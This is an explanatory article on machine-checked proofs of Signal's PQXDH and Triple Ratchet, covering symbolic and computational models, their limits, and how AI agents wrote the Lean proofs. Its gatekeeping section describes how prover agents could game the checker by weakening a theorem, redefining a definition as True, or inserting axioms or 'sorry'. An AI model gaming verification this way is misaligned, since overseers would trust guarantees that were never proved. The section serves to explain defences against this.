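In these models the attacker carries all the messages. Every term Alice sends is added to the attacker's collection, and Bob receives only terms that the attacker can derive and chooses to deliver. The attacker can therefore block a message by not delivering it, or replay it by delivering it twice.

A hostile server doesn't need to be modeled separately, because the attacker can act as the server. When Alice asks for Bob's keys, the attacker can withhold Bob's one-time curve prekey, so she leaves DH4 out of the handshake. But the attacker can't forge Bob's signed prekey, because no rule produces Bob's signature without his identity private key.

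Thefts have to appear in the model as well. Jeanteur and colleagues record a run of a protocol as a trace, a list of events in order, and the possible events include sending a message and the attacker's taking over a participant. A security property is then a claim about every possible trace. For the toy examples, two such claims might be:

```
Secrecy          if the attacker can derive c, then the attacker has stolen k

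Authentication   if Bob accepts m as Alice's, then Alice sent m earlier,
                 or the attacker had already stolen k
```

Forward secrecy depends on the order of events. In Signal's key chain, a rule derives MK3 from CK2, but no rule leads from CK2 back to MK1, so a thief who takes only CK2 can't read message 1. A theorem must still specify which earlier messages are protected, because a promise of secrecy for everything sent before the theft would be false. Suppose Alice has sent message 1, but it hasn't reached Bob's phone. Alice's phone has already deleted CK0, but Bob's still needs it, so a thief who copies Bob's keys at that moment can derive MK1 and read the message. A thief who copies the keys that a phone stores for late messages can read those messages too.

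*Automated formal analysis of Signal’s Double Ratchet* (Cheval, Jacomme and Richards, 2026) tracks which stolen value exposes which message key. In the paper's main model, the thief can take anything in a phone's current state: the root key, the chain keys, the current Diffie-Hellman private key, and any stored but unused message keys.

### The theorems about Signal

DeepMind's project produced ten theorems in all, according to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*. Chaudhuri and colleagues cover the symbolic proofs in a section and an appendix of their write-up. News articles describe the theorems in words.

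*Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats ...* (anoni.net community, 2026) gives the fullest of these descriptions. The attacker in DeepMind's proofs controls the network and Signal's servers, and can also steal long-term keys or the complete state of one of the two users. The article lists the guarantees against this attacker for the symbolic and computational proofs together: forward secrecy, secrecy and authentication of the handshake, and post-compromise security.

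EconoTimes attributes the confidentiality and authenticity of messages, forward secrecy and post-compromise security to the computational analyses, which covered PQXDH together with the Triple Ratchet. This doesn't rule out symbolic proofs of the same properties. Both articles attribute one result to the symbolic analyses, the secrecy of the handshake against a future quantum attacker.

The post-compromise security result is that if an attacker steals the current keys, later messages become secret again as long as the attacker doesn't actively interfere at the next key update. Some condition like this is unavoidable, since an attacker who interferes can keep their access by inserting their own ratchet key.

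The strength of the theorem depends heavily on how much the condition demands, though. Cheval and colleagues point out that two earlier symbolic analyses of Signal proved only a weak form, in which the attacker must stay passive from the theft until the message in question. They prove a stronger form, in which the attacker needs to be passive for only one step in that interval. The condition that the anoni.net community reports is closer to the stronger form, since it concerns a single update.

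DeepMind's theorems also assume that Alice and Bob have each other's identity keys from the start. Symbolic Software (2026) used Verifpal, a symbolic tool, to analyse a model of Signal in which the attacker could replace both users' identity keys. All six of the confidentiality and authentication properties it tested failed. Any theorem of this kind needs some assumption about identity keys, because if Alice has the attacker's key under Bob's name, she is running the protocol correctly with the attacker.

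### Handshake secrecy against a future quantum computer

The anoni.net community and EconoTimes both report that, in the symbolic model, the secret Alice and Bob agree on with PQXDH stays secret from an attacker who gets a quantum computer later. Symbolic models commonly represent a quantum computer as an event in the trace, after which the attacker can break every primitive that doesn't resist quantum computers. The following illustration, which is not DeepMind's formal statement, shows why the secret stays secret after this event.

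PQXDH needs a few more rules than the door code. A person with the private number *x* can compute the public key *xG*, and a person with *x* and *yG* can compute the shared value *xyG*. There is normally no way back from *xG* to *x*. The quantum computer adds one. The KEM has its own rule, which the quantum computer leaves as it was:

```
Always               from the KEM ciphertext and Bob's KEM private key   derive  SS
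Once the attacker has
a quantum computer   from xG                                             derive  x
```

The attacker records Alice's handshake this year and waits. When the quantum computer arrives, the attacker has the following:

```
recorded         the public halves of IK_A, EK_A, IK_B, SPK_B and OPK_B,
                 and the KEM ciphertext
can now derive   all five private halves, and from them DH1, DH2, DH3 and DH4
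still lacks      SS
```

*SK* is a KDF output, and deriving it requires all five inputs, of which the attacker has four. The only rule that could supply the fifth requires Bob's KEM private key, which the attacker can't derive from anything on the list. Stealing every curve private key from both phones wouldn't help, because the quantum computer already provides those keys.

The argument has two conditions that any correct version of the theorem must include in some form. First, nobody may steal the KEM private key that Bob uses in this handshake. A thief has little time to steal a one-time KEM key, but the last-resort key stays on Bob's phone for longer. A thief who copies its private half can derive *SS* from the recorded ciphertext and use the quantum computer to recover the handshake's other secrets.

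Second, the KEM key that Alice used must really be Bob's. Kret and Schmidt acknowledge in the specification that an attacker who already has a quantum computer during the handshake can forge a KEM key. This is why the theorem is about a future quantum computer.

So the theorem doesn't guarantee authentication once quantum computers exist, because anyone who has one can pose as Bob in new handshakes. It also covers only the first shared secret. SPQR is meant to provide recovery from a later theft, even against an attacker with a quantum computer. But according to the anoni.net community, DeepMind's researchers proved only that the Triple Ratchet is no weaker than the older Double Ratchet. They did not prove that SPQR provides this additional recovery.

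Cheval and colleagues reach a similar result by modelling SPQR as completely insecure and showing that the other guarantees still hold. This eases the worry that the new ratchet might have weakened the old one. But because the proof assumes that SPQR provides no security, it can't show that adding SPQR helps.

Antipov likewise writes that some of DeepMind's proofs account for a quantum adversary without establishing full post-quantum security. The theorem does cover the case that led Signal to introduce PQXDH, where someone collects handshakes now in the hope of breaking them decades later.

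### From terms to bytes

A compiled program reads and writes bytes rather than terms, so a theorem about terms applies to it only if somebody proves that those bytes correspond to terms. The cryptographic functions are the easiest example. DeepMind's proofs don't cover the code of these functions and instead use specifications of how each one should behave. If a specification defines the encryption function's output as the encryption of *m* under *k*, a proof can match the output bytes with the term enc(*m*, *k*) without examining how the function computes them. DeepMind's published Lean files contain the definitions that its proofs use for this step.

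The parts of the program around those functions can still go wrong, because one string of bytes may correspond to two different terms. Here is an invented example. Bob's program signs two kinds of 32-byte value with the same key: his own prekeys, and random challenges that a server sends to check that he is online. In the model these are different terms, and nobody can turn one into the other:

```
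sign(prekey(x), Bob's key)        sign(challenge(x), Bob's key)
```

If the program signs just the 32 bytes in both cases, the two signatures are identical. An attacker can send their own public key as a "challenge", get Bob's signature on it, and present it to Alice as Bob's signed prekey. This attack works on the phone even though the protocol is secure in the model. A simulation proof of the kind described earlier would fail, because Alice's program accepts a signature that the model's Alice rejects. The programmer could fix this by putting a different label byte in front of each kind of value before signing it.

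There is some evidence that DeepMind's symbolic theorems depend on the compiled code in this way, not only on Signal's design. EconoTimes reports that when the team put two old bugs back into test binaries, its agents proved that each bug violated a symbolic theorem. The bugs were mistakes in libsignal's code, so a theorem about Signal's design alone would have remained true.

### Which errors a symbolic proof rules out

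Both of those bugs were errors of logic rather than weaknesses in a cipher or signature. By Antipov's account, one caused the program to save an unsafe session state and the other broke a check on a public key. Symbolic proofs are well suited to such cases, where the primitives work perfectly but the program uses them in the wrong order or with the wrong data.

Cheval and colleagues found an error of this kind in the Double Ratchet's specification, which gives the decryption procedure as Python code. Before Bob has received anything, his receiving chain key and his record of the other side's ratchet key are both None, Python's empty value. When a message arrives, the procedure compares the ratchet key in the header with the one on record and performs a ratchet step if they differ. If an attacker sends a header whose ratchet key is None, the two match, so the procedure skips the ratchet step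 and derives the message key from the empty chain key. Anyone can compute that message key, so the attacker can forge the first message Bob receives.

ProVerif, a tool for symbolic analysis, found this attack automatically because the researchers had modelled the specification so closely. They found no existing implementation with the flaw, mainly because the key exchange that normally comes first leaves the ratchet in a slightly different starting state. Signal's developers have since dealt with the flaw. A person reading the specification could easily miss it, because people don't expect an empty value to arrive over the network, but a symbolic proof has to cover every term that the attacker can derive, including unlikely ones.

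The same proof would offer no protection against short tags. In the symbolic model a tag is MAC(*k*, *m*), which has no length, so the proof is the same for one-byte tags as for 32-byte tags. Yet an attacker who sends a forged message with a random one-byte tag has a 1 in 256 chance of success. Similarly, the model treats the door code *c* as impossible to guess, but a burglar could try all 10,000 four-digit codes. The proof of the symbolic theorem would also remain valid if a faulty random number generator could produce only a million different keys.

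Symbolic models also can't represent partial leaks, such as an attacker learning half the bits of a key. The attacker either derives the key or doesn't. This is one reason the symbolic results don't establish how well the actual bytes are kept secret, a limitation the anoni.net community notes.

Another limitation is that a proof covers only the attacks that its rules allow. Some ciphers combine each bit of the message with one bit derived from the key, so flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the message. In the standard encoding of text, the digits 1 and 9 differ in a single bit. An attacker who knows that a message begins "10 pounds" can therefore change it to "90 pounds" without having the key. The four rules at the start of this section don't allow this step, so a proof based on them would rule out an attack that works. Messengers add authentication tags to encrypted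 messages to detect such changes. Researchers can add rules to cover more attacks. LeanDY includes rules for XOR, the operation that these ciphers use to combine bits, although Jeanteur and colleagues remark that XOR's algebra makes symbolic reasoning notoriously difficult.

The computational model removes most of these idealisations. Keys and tags have lengths, attackers can guess, and the theorem limits how often they succeed. This makes the proof more complicated, because it must account for the probability of every way in which an attack might work, while a symbolic proof about stolen keys and reordered messages can rely on an argument like the one about harmless terms. Both kinds of proof are therefore useful, but DeepMind's two sets of theorems don't cover the same attackers. The computational proofs consider only attackers with conventional computers. Only the symbolic theorem covers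 someone who records a PQXDH handshake today and gets a quantum computer later, and it assumes that the KEM is unbreakable and gives no probability that the attacker will fail.

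## Proofs that bound an attacker's chance of success

In a computational model, messages, keys and tags are strings of bits, and no list of rules limits what the attacker can derive. The attacker is any program that finishes within a stated amount of work, and it may guess at random. Such a program can flip one bit of a ciphertext to turn "10 pounds" into "90 pounds", so the proof has to cover that attack even if nobody thought of it. Work is limited because a program with unlimited time could try every key. The attacker could still guess correctly, so a theorem can only put an upper limit, or bound, on the probability that an attack succeeds.

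### Games and advantage

Cryptographers state these theorems with games. A game draws the secret keys, answers the attacker's requests, and decides at the end whether the attacker has won. For the tags in the toy protocol, where Alice sends MAC(*k*, *m*) with each message *m*, the textbook game goes like this:

```
1. Draw a key k at random.
2. The attacker names messages, one at a time, and gets MAC(k, m) for each.
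3. The attacker outputs a message m* and a tag t*.
```

The attacker wins if t* = MAC(k, m*) and m* was not among the messages in step 2.
```

A proof that allows the attacker to choose everything Alice writes also covers the more common attackers who can influence only some of it.

The attacker's advantage measures how well they do. In this game it is the probability of winning:

```
Adv_forge(B) = Pr[ B wins ]
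```

A program that outputs a random eight-byte tag has an advantage of 2^-64.

Secrecy needs a different game. It isn't enough that the attacker can't recover Alice's whole message, since learning whether she wrote "yes" or "no" could be all they wanted. So the attacker names two messages of the same length, the game flips a coin and encrypts one of them, and the attacker guesses which. Anyone can be right half the time, so the advantage is the distance from one half:

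```
Adv_secrecy(A) = | Pr[ A guesses right ] − 1/2 |
```

An attacker who is right 51 per cent of the time has an advantage of 0.01. This game also detects the partial leaks that a symbolic model can't represent. If a ciphertext revealed only the first letter of the message, the attacker could choose two messages with different first letters and win every time. The messages must be the same length because a ciphertext usually reveals roughly how long its message is.

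### Reductions

Nobody knows how to prove unconditionally that a real MAC is hard to forge. A general proof would also show that P ≠ NP, which is an open problem. Cryptographers instead prove that anyone who can break the protocol can also break the primitive. The proof, called a reduction, shows how to turn any attacker A on the protocol into a program B that wins the primitive's game.

In the toy protocol's game, A controls the network, chooses what Alice sends, and wins if Bob accepts a message that Alice never sent. B has to win the forging game without knowing *k*. It runs A and plays the parts of Alice and Bob:

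```
A has Alice send m                   B requests the tag for m and gives A both
A delivers a message Alice sent      B compares its tag with the one B requested
A delivers a message of its own      B can't check the tag, so it answers "rejected"
```

The last answer is wrong if A has managed to forge a tag. Suppose A delivers at most *q* messages of its own. Before starting, B picks a random number *j* from 1 to *q*, and when A delivers the *j*-th of these messages, B stops and outputs it as its forgery. If A does fool Bob, there is one chance in *q* that B picked the first delivery that worked. Every answer B gave before that delivery was correct, so A behaved just as it would have with the real Alice and Bob. This gives

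```
Adv_auth(A) ≤ q · Adv_forge(B)
```

B does hardly more work than A. So if no feasible program has a real chance of forging a tag, none has a real chance of fooling Bob, provided *q* isn't enormous. The premise about forging is called a hardness assumption, and the theorem depends on it. In *Adversary models*, part of a set of definitions for PQXDH, the Beneficial AI Foundation points out that the symbolic theorems contain no such assumption, because their primitives are perfect.

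### How a bound grows with the number of messages

The factor *q* has practical consequences. As an illustration, suppose that nobody can forge the toy protocol's tags better than by guessing, so that Adv_forge is 2^-64 for eight-byte tags. Earlier, an invented compiler bug made Bob's program compare only four bytes, which raises it to 2^-32. The bound on the attacker's chance of fooling Bob at least once is then:

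```
messages the attacker delivers    8 bytes compared        4 bytes compared
1,000                             1 in 18 quadrillion     1 in 4.3 million
1 million                         1 in 18 trillion        1 in 4,300
1 billion                         1 in 18 billion         1 in 4.3
```

At a hundred messages a second, sending a billion messages takes about four months. The bound is nearly exact here, because an attacker who tries a billion different tags on one message has about this chance of success.

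A second textbook example concerns secrecy and the key chain. Take a thief who copies CK2 after message 2 and wants to read message 1. The proof moves through a sequence of games, changing one thing at a time:

```
Game 0    CK0 is random. The KDF computes CK1 and MK1 from CK0,
          and CK2 and MK2 from CK1.
Game 1    CK1 and MK1 are new random values. The KDF computes CK2 and MK2 from CK1.
Game 2    CK1, MK1, CK2 and MK2 are all new random values.
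```

The proof assumes that no feasible attacker can tell the KDF's output from random values, except with a negligible advantage ε, if its input is random and secret. The step from Game 0 to Game 1 therefore changes the thief's probability of winning by at most ε. If it changed by more, a program could beat that limit by running the thief and checking whether they win. The same bound holds for the step to Game 2, but only because CK1 is already random by then, so the order of the changes matters. In Game 2 the stolen CK2 is independent of MK1, so it doesn't help the thief. In the real chain, it therefore improves their chance of winning by at most 2ε.

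After *N* messages the limit is *N*ε. If ε were 2^-100, a million messages (about 2^20) would raise it to 2^-80. An attacker on a real messenger can also choose which conversation to attack. In a simple proof, this choice is guessed in advance, as B guessed *j*, which multiplies the limit by the number of conversations. With a trillion conversations (about 2^40), 2^-80 becomes 2^-40, or roughly one in a trillion.

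Cryptographers call this the security loss of a proof. A proof with a large loss fails to exclude an attack, but that doesn't mean one exists. Designers can compensate with larger parameters, which make the protocol slower. *Tightly Secure Authenticated Key Exchange Revisited* (Jager, Kiltz and colleagues, 2021) presents key-exchange protocols that avoid this slowdown because their security loss stays constant however many users and sessions there are.

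Mistakes in reductions and bounds are hard to catch. A crash can confirm a suspected bug in a program, but Mai, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI Agents Find Flaws in Cryptographic Proofs?* that nothing comparable exists for a flaw in a cryptographic proof, and that confirming one takes expert judgement about the assumptions, games, reductions and probabilities. Writing the proof in Lean automates much of this checking, because the kernel rejects a reduction that doesn't work or a bound that doesn't follow. Experts still have to judge whether the game captures the right attacker and whether the assumptions are believable.

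### The theorems about PQXDH and the Triple Ratchet

DeepMind's computational theorems concern four properties of the handshake and the ratchet together: message confidentiality, authenticity, forward secrecy and post-compromise security. Treating the two together is useful because the Triple Ratchet starts from *SK*, and a theorem about the ratchet alone would have to assume that *SK* is random and secret, which the handshake is supposed to ensure.

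The hard part of a game for a protocol like this is deciding which thefts to allow. An attacker who steals the very key they are trying to guess wins every time, so the game must exclude that, and it should exclude as little else as possible. Cryptographers call a session "fresh" if the attacker has done nothing that the game excludes. The Beneficial AI Foundation's *Security properties* gives an example for PQXDH, based on an analysis that Bhargavan and colleagues published in 2024. In this version a session between Alice and Bob is fresh if the attacker has not

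- asked the game for the session's key, from either side;
- stolen both users' identity keys before the session was complete;
- stolen the session's ephemeral key (a condition for forward secrecy).

These conditions alone allow too many thefts. The forged-prekey attack described earlier requires stealing only Bob's identity key, so the session would count as fresh, the thief would win, and a theorem with only these conditions would be false. The foundation adds that the exact condition varies by theorem. Excluding too many thefts is the more dangerous mistake, because the theorem is then true and easier to prove but protects users against fewer attacks.

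The anoni.net community lists the powers of DeepMind's attacker but doesn't say which powers apply to which theorem. The table illustrates how textbook games for the four properties typically differ. DeepMind's exact games are in its published Lean files.

| Property | Theft that the game allows | How the attacker wins |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Keys that don't protect this conversation | Guesses which of two messages Alice encrypted |
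| Authenticity | The same | Gets Bob to accept a message that Alice didn't send |
| Forward secrecy | A user's whole state, after both phones have deleted the message's key | Guesses which of two messages Alice encrypted |
| Post-compromise security | A user's whole state, before the message, if the attacker then leaves the next key update alone | Guesses which of two messages Alice encrypted |

Three of these are the same guessing game with different rules about theft. The anoni.net community reports that DeepMind's theorem uses the condition in the last row.

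EconoTimes reports that the theorems depend on stated assumptions about the primitives, but doesn't list those assumptions. Proofs for protocols built from these primitives usually need at least four: nobody can forge a signature without the private key; nobody can read or alter an encrypted message without the key; the KDF's output looks random to anyone who doesn't know its input; and nobody who sees only *aG* and *bG* can compute *abG*.

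The Diffie-Hellman assumption often has to be stronger than that, because an attacker may be able to check guesses at a Diffie-Hellman output. They can derive a message key from a guess, encrypt something with it, send it to Bob, and watch whether his phone accepts it, which shows whether the guess was right. Many proofs therefore assume that computing *abG* is hard even for someone who can check as many guesses as they like.

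Different security properties depend on different assumptions. Forward secrecy within a single chain, like the chain example, requires only an assumption about the KDF. Recovery after a theft depends on a new Diffie-Hellman output, so a classical proof of post-compromise security can rely on the Diffie-Hellman assumption without considering SPQR's KEM.

News reports on the project give no figure for the attacker's probability of success, so they don't show how quickly DeepMind's bounds grow with the number of messages or conversations, which matters when comparing results. Hashimoto, Katsumata and Wiggers (2025) complain in *Bundled Authenticated Key Exchange* that earlier analyses of Signal's handshake each used a model tailored to one protocol, which made it unclear what security each protocol achieved and hard to compare similar designs.

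Computational analysis of Signal's design predates 2026. *On Secure Messaging* (2018), an Oxford doctoral thesis, extended the classic models of key exchange to cover Signal's ratcheting and formally defined post-compromise security.

### What the restriction to classical attackers leaves unproved

All the computational theorems concern attackers with conventional computers. For a protocol whose designers added two post-quantum components, this is a large restriction. Its effect is visible in the form of a bound. Each assumption contributes a term, and one of the terms for the Double Ratchet looks something like this:

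```
Adv(A) ≤ ... + N · Adv_DH(B) + ...
```

Adv_DH is tiny for a classical attacker. A large quantum computer can recover *a* from *aG*, so Adv_DH is close to 1 for a quantum attacker and the right-hand side is no longer small. The inequality may still be true, but it no longer limits the attacker's chance of success, because every probability is at most 1 anyway.

Besides replacing the Diffie-Hellman term with one for the KEM, the proof would need a reduction that works when A is a quantum program, and some reductions don't. A reduction may save A's state partway through and run it twice from the same point, but an unknown quantum state can't be copied. Many proofs also treat the KDF as a "random oracle", a function whose outputs the game picks at random, and the reduction searches the attacker's queries for the secret. A quantum attacker can query a huge number of inputs in superposition,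 so there is no list of definite queries to search. Cryptographers have techniques for both problems, but using them requires a different proof.

In *Cryptographic assumptions*, the Beneficial AI Foundation defines authentication and its post-quantum version separately and includes a theorem that the post-quantum version implies the ordinary one. A proof of the ordinary version does not establish the post-quantum one.

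DeepMind's results therefore don't bound the chance of success for an attacker who records a PQXDH handshake today and attacks it with a future quantum computer. They also contain no bound for the attacker SPQR is meant to stop, who can do the same and also steals Alice's keys once.

The team did prove that the Triple Ratchet is no weaker than the Double Ratchet, and a short textbook reduction shows why that takes so much less. It starts from the way the phone computes each message key:

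```
message key = KDF( key from the Double Ratchet, key from SPQR )
```

Suppose the Double Ratchet's key looks random to the attacker. Replace it with a key that really is random, then replace the KDF's output with another random value. For one message, the result is

```
Adv_Triple(A) ≤ Adv_Double(B) + Adv_KDF(C)
```

Here B and C are the programs that the reduction builds from A. The argument works even if the attacker knows or has chosen the SPQR key, so it needs no assumption about the KEM. To prove that SPQR helps, one would have to give the attacker the Double Ratchet's key and show that SPQR's key still looks random. That would require an assumption about the KEM's security against quantum attackers, and an argument about how SPQR breaks up its keys, sends the pieces and decides when both phones may start using a new secret.

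### Probabilities and a program that has none

The semantics of AArch64 contains no probabilities, so a theorem about the compiled program can't contain any either. News articles don't describe how DeepMind's proofs get from such a theorem to a bound on an attacker's chance of success, but the general method is counting.

Suppose Alice's program asks the operating system for 32 random bytes, *r*. The guarantee about the binary, *o* = F(*s*, *i*, *r*), then fixes the output for each value of *r*, given the state *s* and the input *i*. In the game, all 2^256 values of *r* are equally likely. If the attacker's program also uses random choices, fix those for the moment. Then each value of *r* leads to one definite outcome, and

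```
Pr[ A wins ] = (number of values of r for which A wins) / 2^256
```

The compiled program and the function F give the same output for every *r*, so the attacker wins against both for the same values of *r*. The attacker's probability of success is therefore the same against both, even after averaging over the attacker's own random choices. Any bound proved for F thus holds unchanged for the machine code. The machine-code proof doesn't involve probability, which is handled entirely in a cryptographic proof that doesn't involve registers.

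The equation must include *r* explicitly. Suppose the model instead let Alice choose any number as a new private key, and the program ignored *r* and always chose 7. Every run of the program would match some run of the model, so a simulation proof could succeed even though an attacker could guess the key immediately. With the equation, the proof fails because F's output changes with *r* and the program's does not.

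The equation can't establish that *r* is random. The game is defined to draw it at random, as it draws the long-term keys in its first step. DeepMind's proof leaves out key generation, so the bounds apply to Signal's users only if the unverified code draws keys as the game does.

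## How AI agents wrote the specifications and proofs

Antipov reports that five specialists spent four weeks directing AI agents to write the Signal proofs. The work totals 6.5 million lines of Lean, an average of about 160 lines a minute, day and night. The technical write-up has nine authors, so the five were presumably not the only contributors.

Chaudhuri and colleagues describe two kinds of agent. One writes specifications with guidance from people. The other, a team of provers, works autonomously, and its proofs must then pass a gatekeeping step.

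### Writing the specifications

People decided what Signal ought to guarantee. According to the announcement, as Schneier quotes it, the researchers then worked with a mix of AI models to turn these goals into formal statements, and human experts reviewed every statement. Antipov names two of the models, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

An invented example shows what a reviewer has to look for. Suppose the goal is that a thief who copies the keys of Bob's chat with Alice can't read the messages he received earlier. An agent might offer any of these drafts:

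In Draft A, an attacker who copies the chat's keys from Bob's phone at time t cannot derive a message m that Alice sent before t.

In Draft B, an attacker copies the chat's keys from Bob's phone at time t, after the phone has decrypted message m. If the attacker never learns m's key, the attacker cannot derive m.

Draft C   If a thief copies the chat's keys from Bob's phone at time t,
          Bob's phone decrypted m before t, and the attacker steals
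          nothing else, then the attacker cannot derive m.
```

Draft A is false because *m* may still be on its way to Bob when the theft happens. Agents that try to prove the draft will fail and may find this counterexample, so somebody will notice the error and correct it.

Draft B is true but nearly worthless, because it assumes that the attacker lacks the one key that opens *m*, which is what forward secrecy was supposed to establish. Even a program that kept every old key on the phone forever would satisfy it. Lean would accept a short proof of Draft B, and the mistake would remain until a person read the statement and saw that it assumed what needed to be proved. Failed proofs therefore expose specifications that are too strong, but not ones that are too weak.

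A statement can also contain assumptions that no run satisfies together, for example that Bob's phone decrypted *m* before *t* and that Alice sent it after *t*. Any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions. Researchers can guard against this mistake by separately proving that at least one run meets all the assumptions.

AI models often get the meaning wrong when they translate mathematics into Lean. Ganesh (2026) warns in *AIProver* that a translation can compile without preserving the theorem's meaning. The paper tests AIProver, a system for translating research-level theorems and proofs. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, produced semantically correct translations 41.9 per cent of the time by itself and 79.8 per cent with AIProver's help. OpenAI's Codex went from 34.1 to 62.4 per cent. The test used mathematical theorems rather than software specifications, and it required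 a faithful proof as well as a faithful statement, so the rates don't carry over directly to Signal. But even the best result had a failure rate of about one in five, which is a good reason to have experts read every statement.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), a paper on security software that AI agents wrote and verified in the programming language Ada/SPARK, concludes that "an agent can only achieve what it receives feedback on". Lean gives a prover exact feedback on every attempt. It gives much less feedback on a specification, because it can detect a badly formed statement but not one that is about the wrong thing. People have to catch that second kind of error, which is a plausible reason for guiding the specification agent and leaving the provers alone.

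### Searching for the proofs

DeepMind built its earlier Lean systems for mathematics. AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof Nexus followed in May 2026. Its agents write Lean proofs for research mathematics, according to Aarhus University, and a compiler verifies every logical step.

For Signal, prover agents running on Gemini Carbon connected the approved statements to the compiled program through the AArch64 semantics.

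An agent of this kind usually proposes a proof, runs Lean, reads the errors and tries again. The message counter from earlier can serve as an illustration. Suppose that an agent needs the fact that adding 1 to a 64-bit count makes it larger:

```lean
theorem count_grows (v : BitVec 64) : v < v + 1
```

Lean has a tactic that decides statements about numbers of a fixed size. Here it would fail and report a counterexample, *v* = 2^64 − 1, where the count wraps round to 0. The agent could respond by excluding that number, which looks like this in hexadecimal:

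```lean
theorem count_grows (v : BitVec 64)
    (h : v ≠ 0xFFFFFFFFFFFFFFFF) : v < v + 1
```

This version is true and the tactic proves it. But any proof that uses it must now show that the count hasn't already reached its maximum. At a million messages a second, reaching it would take more than half a million years. That isn't a proof in Lean, so either the program must contain a check that stops it earlier, or the specification must limit how many messages a run may contain.

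The agent was free to add the assumption because `count_grows` is only a lemma used to prove the approved theorem. If the assumption is unreasonable, some later proof that uses the lemma will get stuck trying to prove it. No later proof depends on the approved theorem, so an extra assumption there would weaken the guarantee.

Lemmas also let agents divide the work. One agent can prove a theorem from ten lemmas that nobody has proved yet, while ten others try to prove the lemmas. This works because Lean accepts the word `sorry` in place of a missing proof and gives a warning. If a lemma turns out to be false, the first agent has to find a proof that doesn't use it. Two agents can't each use the other's lemma to prove their own, because a Lean proof may use only theorems that Lean has already processed.

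A separate project shows how such a team can work, though DeepMind's provers may be organised differently. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents verified xv6, a small teaching operating system, in Rocq, a proof assistant comparable to Lean. Many Claude Code agents ran in parallel, each with its own copy of the project's files. An agent changed some files, ran the checker, and merged its work with the other agents'. The agents kept notes in the shared files, including a record of failed approaches so that other agents could avoid repeating them. The project produced 1.6 million lines of Rocq, about a quarter of the length of DeepMind's development.

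The xv6 agents could edit specifications as well as proofs. This is convenient because an agent often discovers halfway through a proof that a lemma needs to be stated differently. But someone then has to check that the final theorem is still the one people wanted.

### Gatekeeping

AlphaProof Code accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification. This requirement is needed because the kernel establishes only that a proof matches whatever statement comes with it. Without it, an agent told to get a file through the checker could avoid a hard proof by substituting a statement that is easier to prove.

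The toy protocol, in which Bob should accept only messages from Alice, can illustrate three of them. The approved file might contain this definition and this theorem:

```lean
def AliceSent (t : Trace) (m : Message) : Prop :=
  Event.send alice m ∈ t

theorem authentic (t : Trace) (m : Message) :
    BobAccepts t m → AliceSent t m
```

The definition means that the trace *t* includes Alice's sending *m*. An agent could add the assumption that no attacker is present, and prove the weaker theorem. A reviewer who compared the two statements would notice. The agent could also leave the theorem alone and change the definition above it:

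```lean
def AliceSent (t : Trace) (m : Message) : Prop := True
```

Now every message counts as one that Alice sent, and the proof takes one line. The theorem's wording is still exactly what the experts approved. The changed definition could be many files away in a development with thousands of definitions.

The agent could also declare the conclusion as an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. The placeholder `sorry` has the same effect, since Lean treats the missing proof as an axiom.

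An agent can do any of this without intending to deceive. It may add a temporary axiom and never return to it, or "repair" a definition it takes for a mistake.

The usual defence is to keep the approved statements and definitions where the provers can't change them, and to check each finished proof against that copy. Lean can also list every axiom a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms, so any others need an explanation. Some tactics speed up large calculations by running compiled code, which means readers must also trust Lean's compiler, and this dependence shows up in the list of axioms.

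A bug in the kernel could still make it accept a false theorem, but independent kernels can reveal the bug. If one kernel accepts a proof and another rejects it, at least one of them has a bug. According to Lean's own website (Lean, 2026), anyone can submit a new kernel to a public site that hosts them. Outsiders can check DeepMind's published proofs with a kernel of their choice.

### What people still had to read

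After the proofs were complete, the agents audited them and marked the places that a person needed to review. According to the announcement, these places made up one per cent of the codebase, which meant a massive time saving.

That figure is hard to reconcile with the others, since one per cent of 6.5 million lines is 65,000 and the trusted specifications and machine semantics total only about 26,000. The two numbers may measure different things, because an audit could also flag parts of a proof that merely looked odd.

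The reported total also varies. The short description attached to Kohli and Chaudhuri's announcement for search engines to display gives "over three million lines" of proof, but the announcement's text gives over six million. The description may come from an earlier count. The one per cent figure may too, since 26,000 lines are 0.9 per cent of three million, but this is only a guess from the arithmetic.

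If an agent overlooks a bad definition when choosing what to flag in an audit, Lean won't catch the omission. But a simple program can collect the lines that need reading without relying on an agent's judgement, because a theorem's meaning depends only on its statement, the definitions in that statement, the definitions inside those, and so on. The experts also reviewed every specification, so their check of these statements didn't depend on the audit.

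### The objection that nobody can read the proofs

Clive Robinson, a commenter on Schneier's blog, asked who was going to read all six million lines of DeepMind's development and who would be able to take them in. He compared the development with a paperback of about 10,000 lines and 350 pages. By that measure, it fills 650 paperbacks. Reading one line every five seconds, forty hours a week, would take more than four years.

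Most of the 1.6 million lines described in the xv6 paper are proofs, which the paper calls "at some level, irrelevant" as long as the checker validates them and they prove the right top-level theorem. This seems right as far as the truth of the theorem goes. Without a checker, people have to read a long proof line by line to find out whether it is correct, and they are not very good at this, whereas the checker's kernel does it better.

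The 26,000 trusted lines are more feasible to read, at about the length of two or three of Robinson's paperbacks. Even at a minute per line, five people could finish them in a little over two weeks. But they are much harder to read than a novel, and a single "before" that should have been "after" can invalidate a guarantee. Any serious mistake in DeepMind's result is more likely to be in these lines than in the 6.5 million that nobody reads.

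Robinson also pointed out that language models have trouble with problems unlike those in their training data. This affects only whether an agent succeeds at a proof, but it is a more serious worry for the specifications, because a model that misunderstands an unusual feature of Signal's ratchet may write a plausible statement about a slightly different protocol, and a tired reviewer may approve it.

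One drawback of unread proofs is that nobody learns much from them. The earlier argument about harmless terms shows why an attacker without the key can't get the door code, and a reader could adapt it to another protocol. A machine-written proof may contain equally useful ideas, but somebody would have to extract them. The agents had little reason to keep the proofs short or clear, since the kernel accepts any valid proof, however long or unclear. People will probably need agents to update the proof for a new version of libsignal.

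### Time and cost

Five people worked for four weeks, or twenty person-weeks in total, which is very little labour for a proof of this size. Computing is the other large expense, and Antipov writes that DeepMind did not disclose what the experiment cost.

*The Prover Is the Judge* reports that agents cut the cost of its verified software by a factor of roughly 20 to 40. Those agents had an advantage over DeepMind's provers because they wrote the programs as well as the proofs, so they could choose code that was easy to verify. DeepMind's provers had to work with the machine code the compiler produced.

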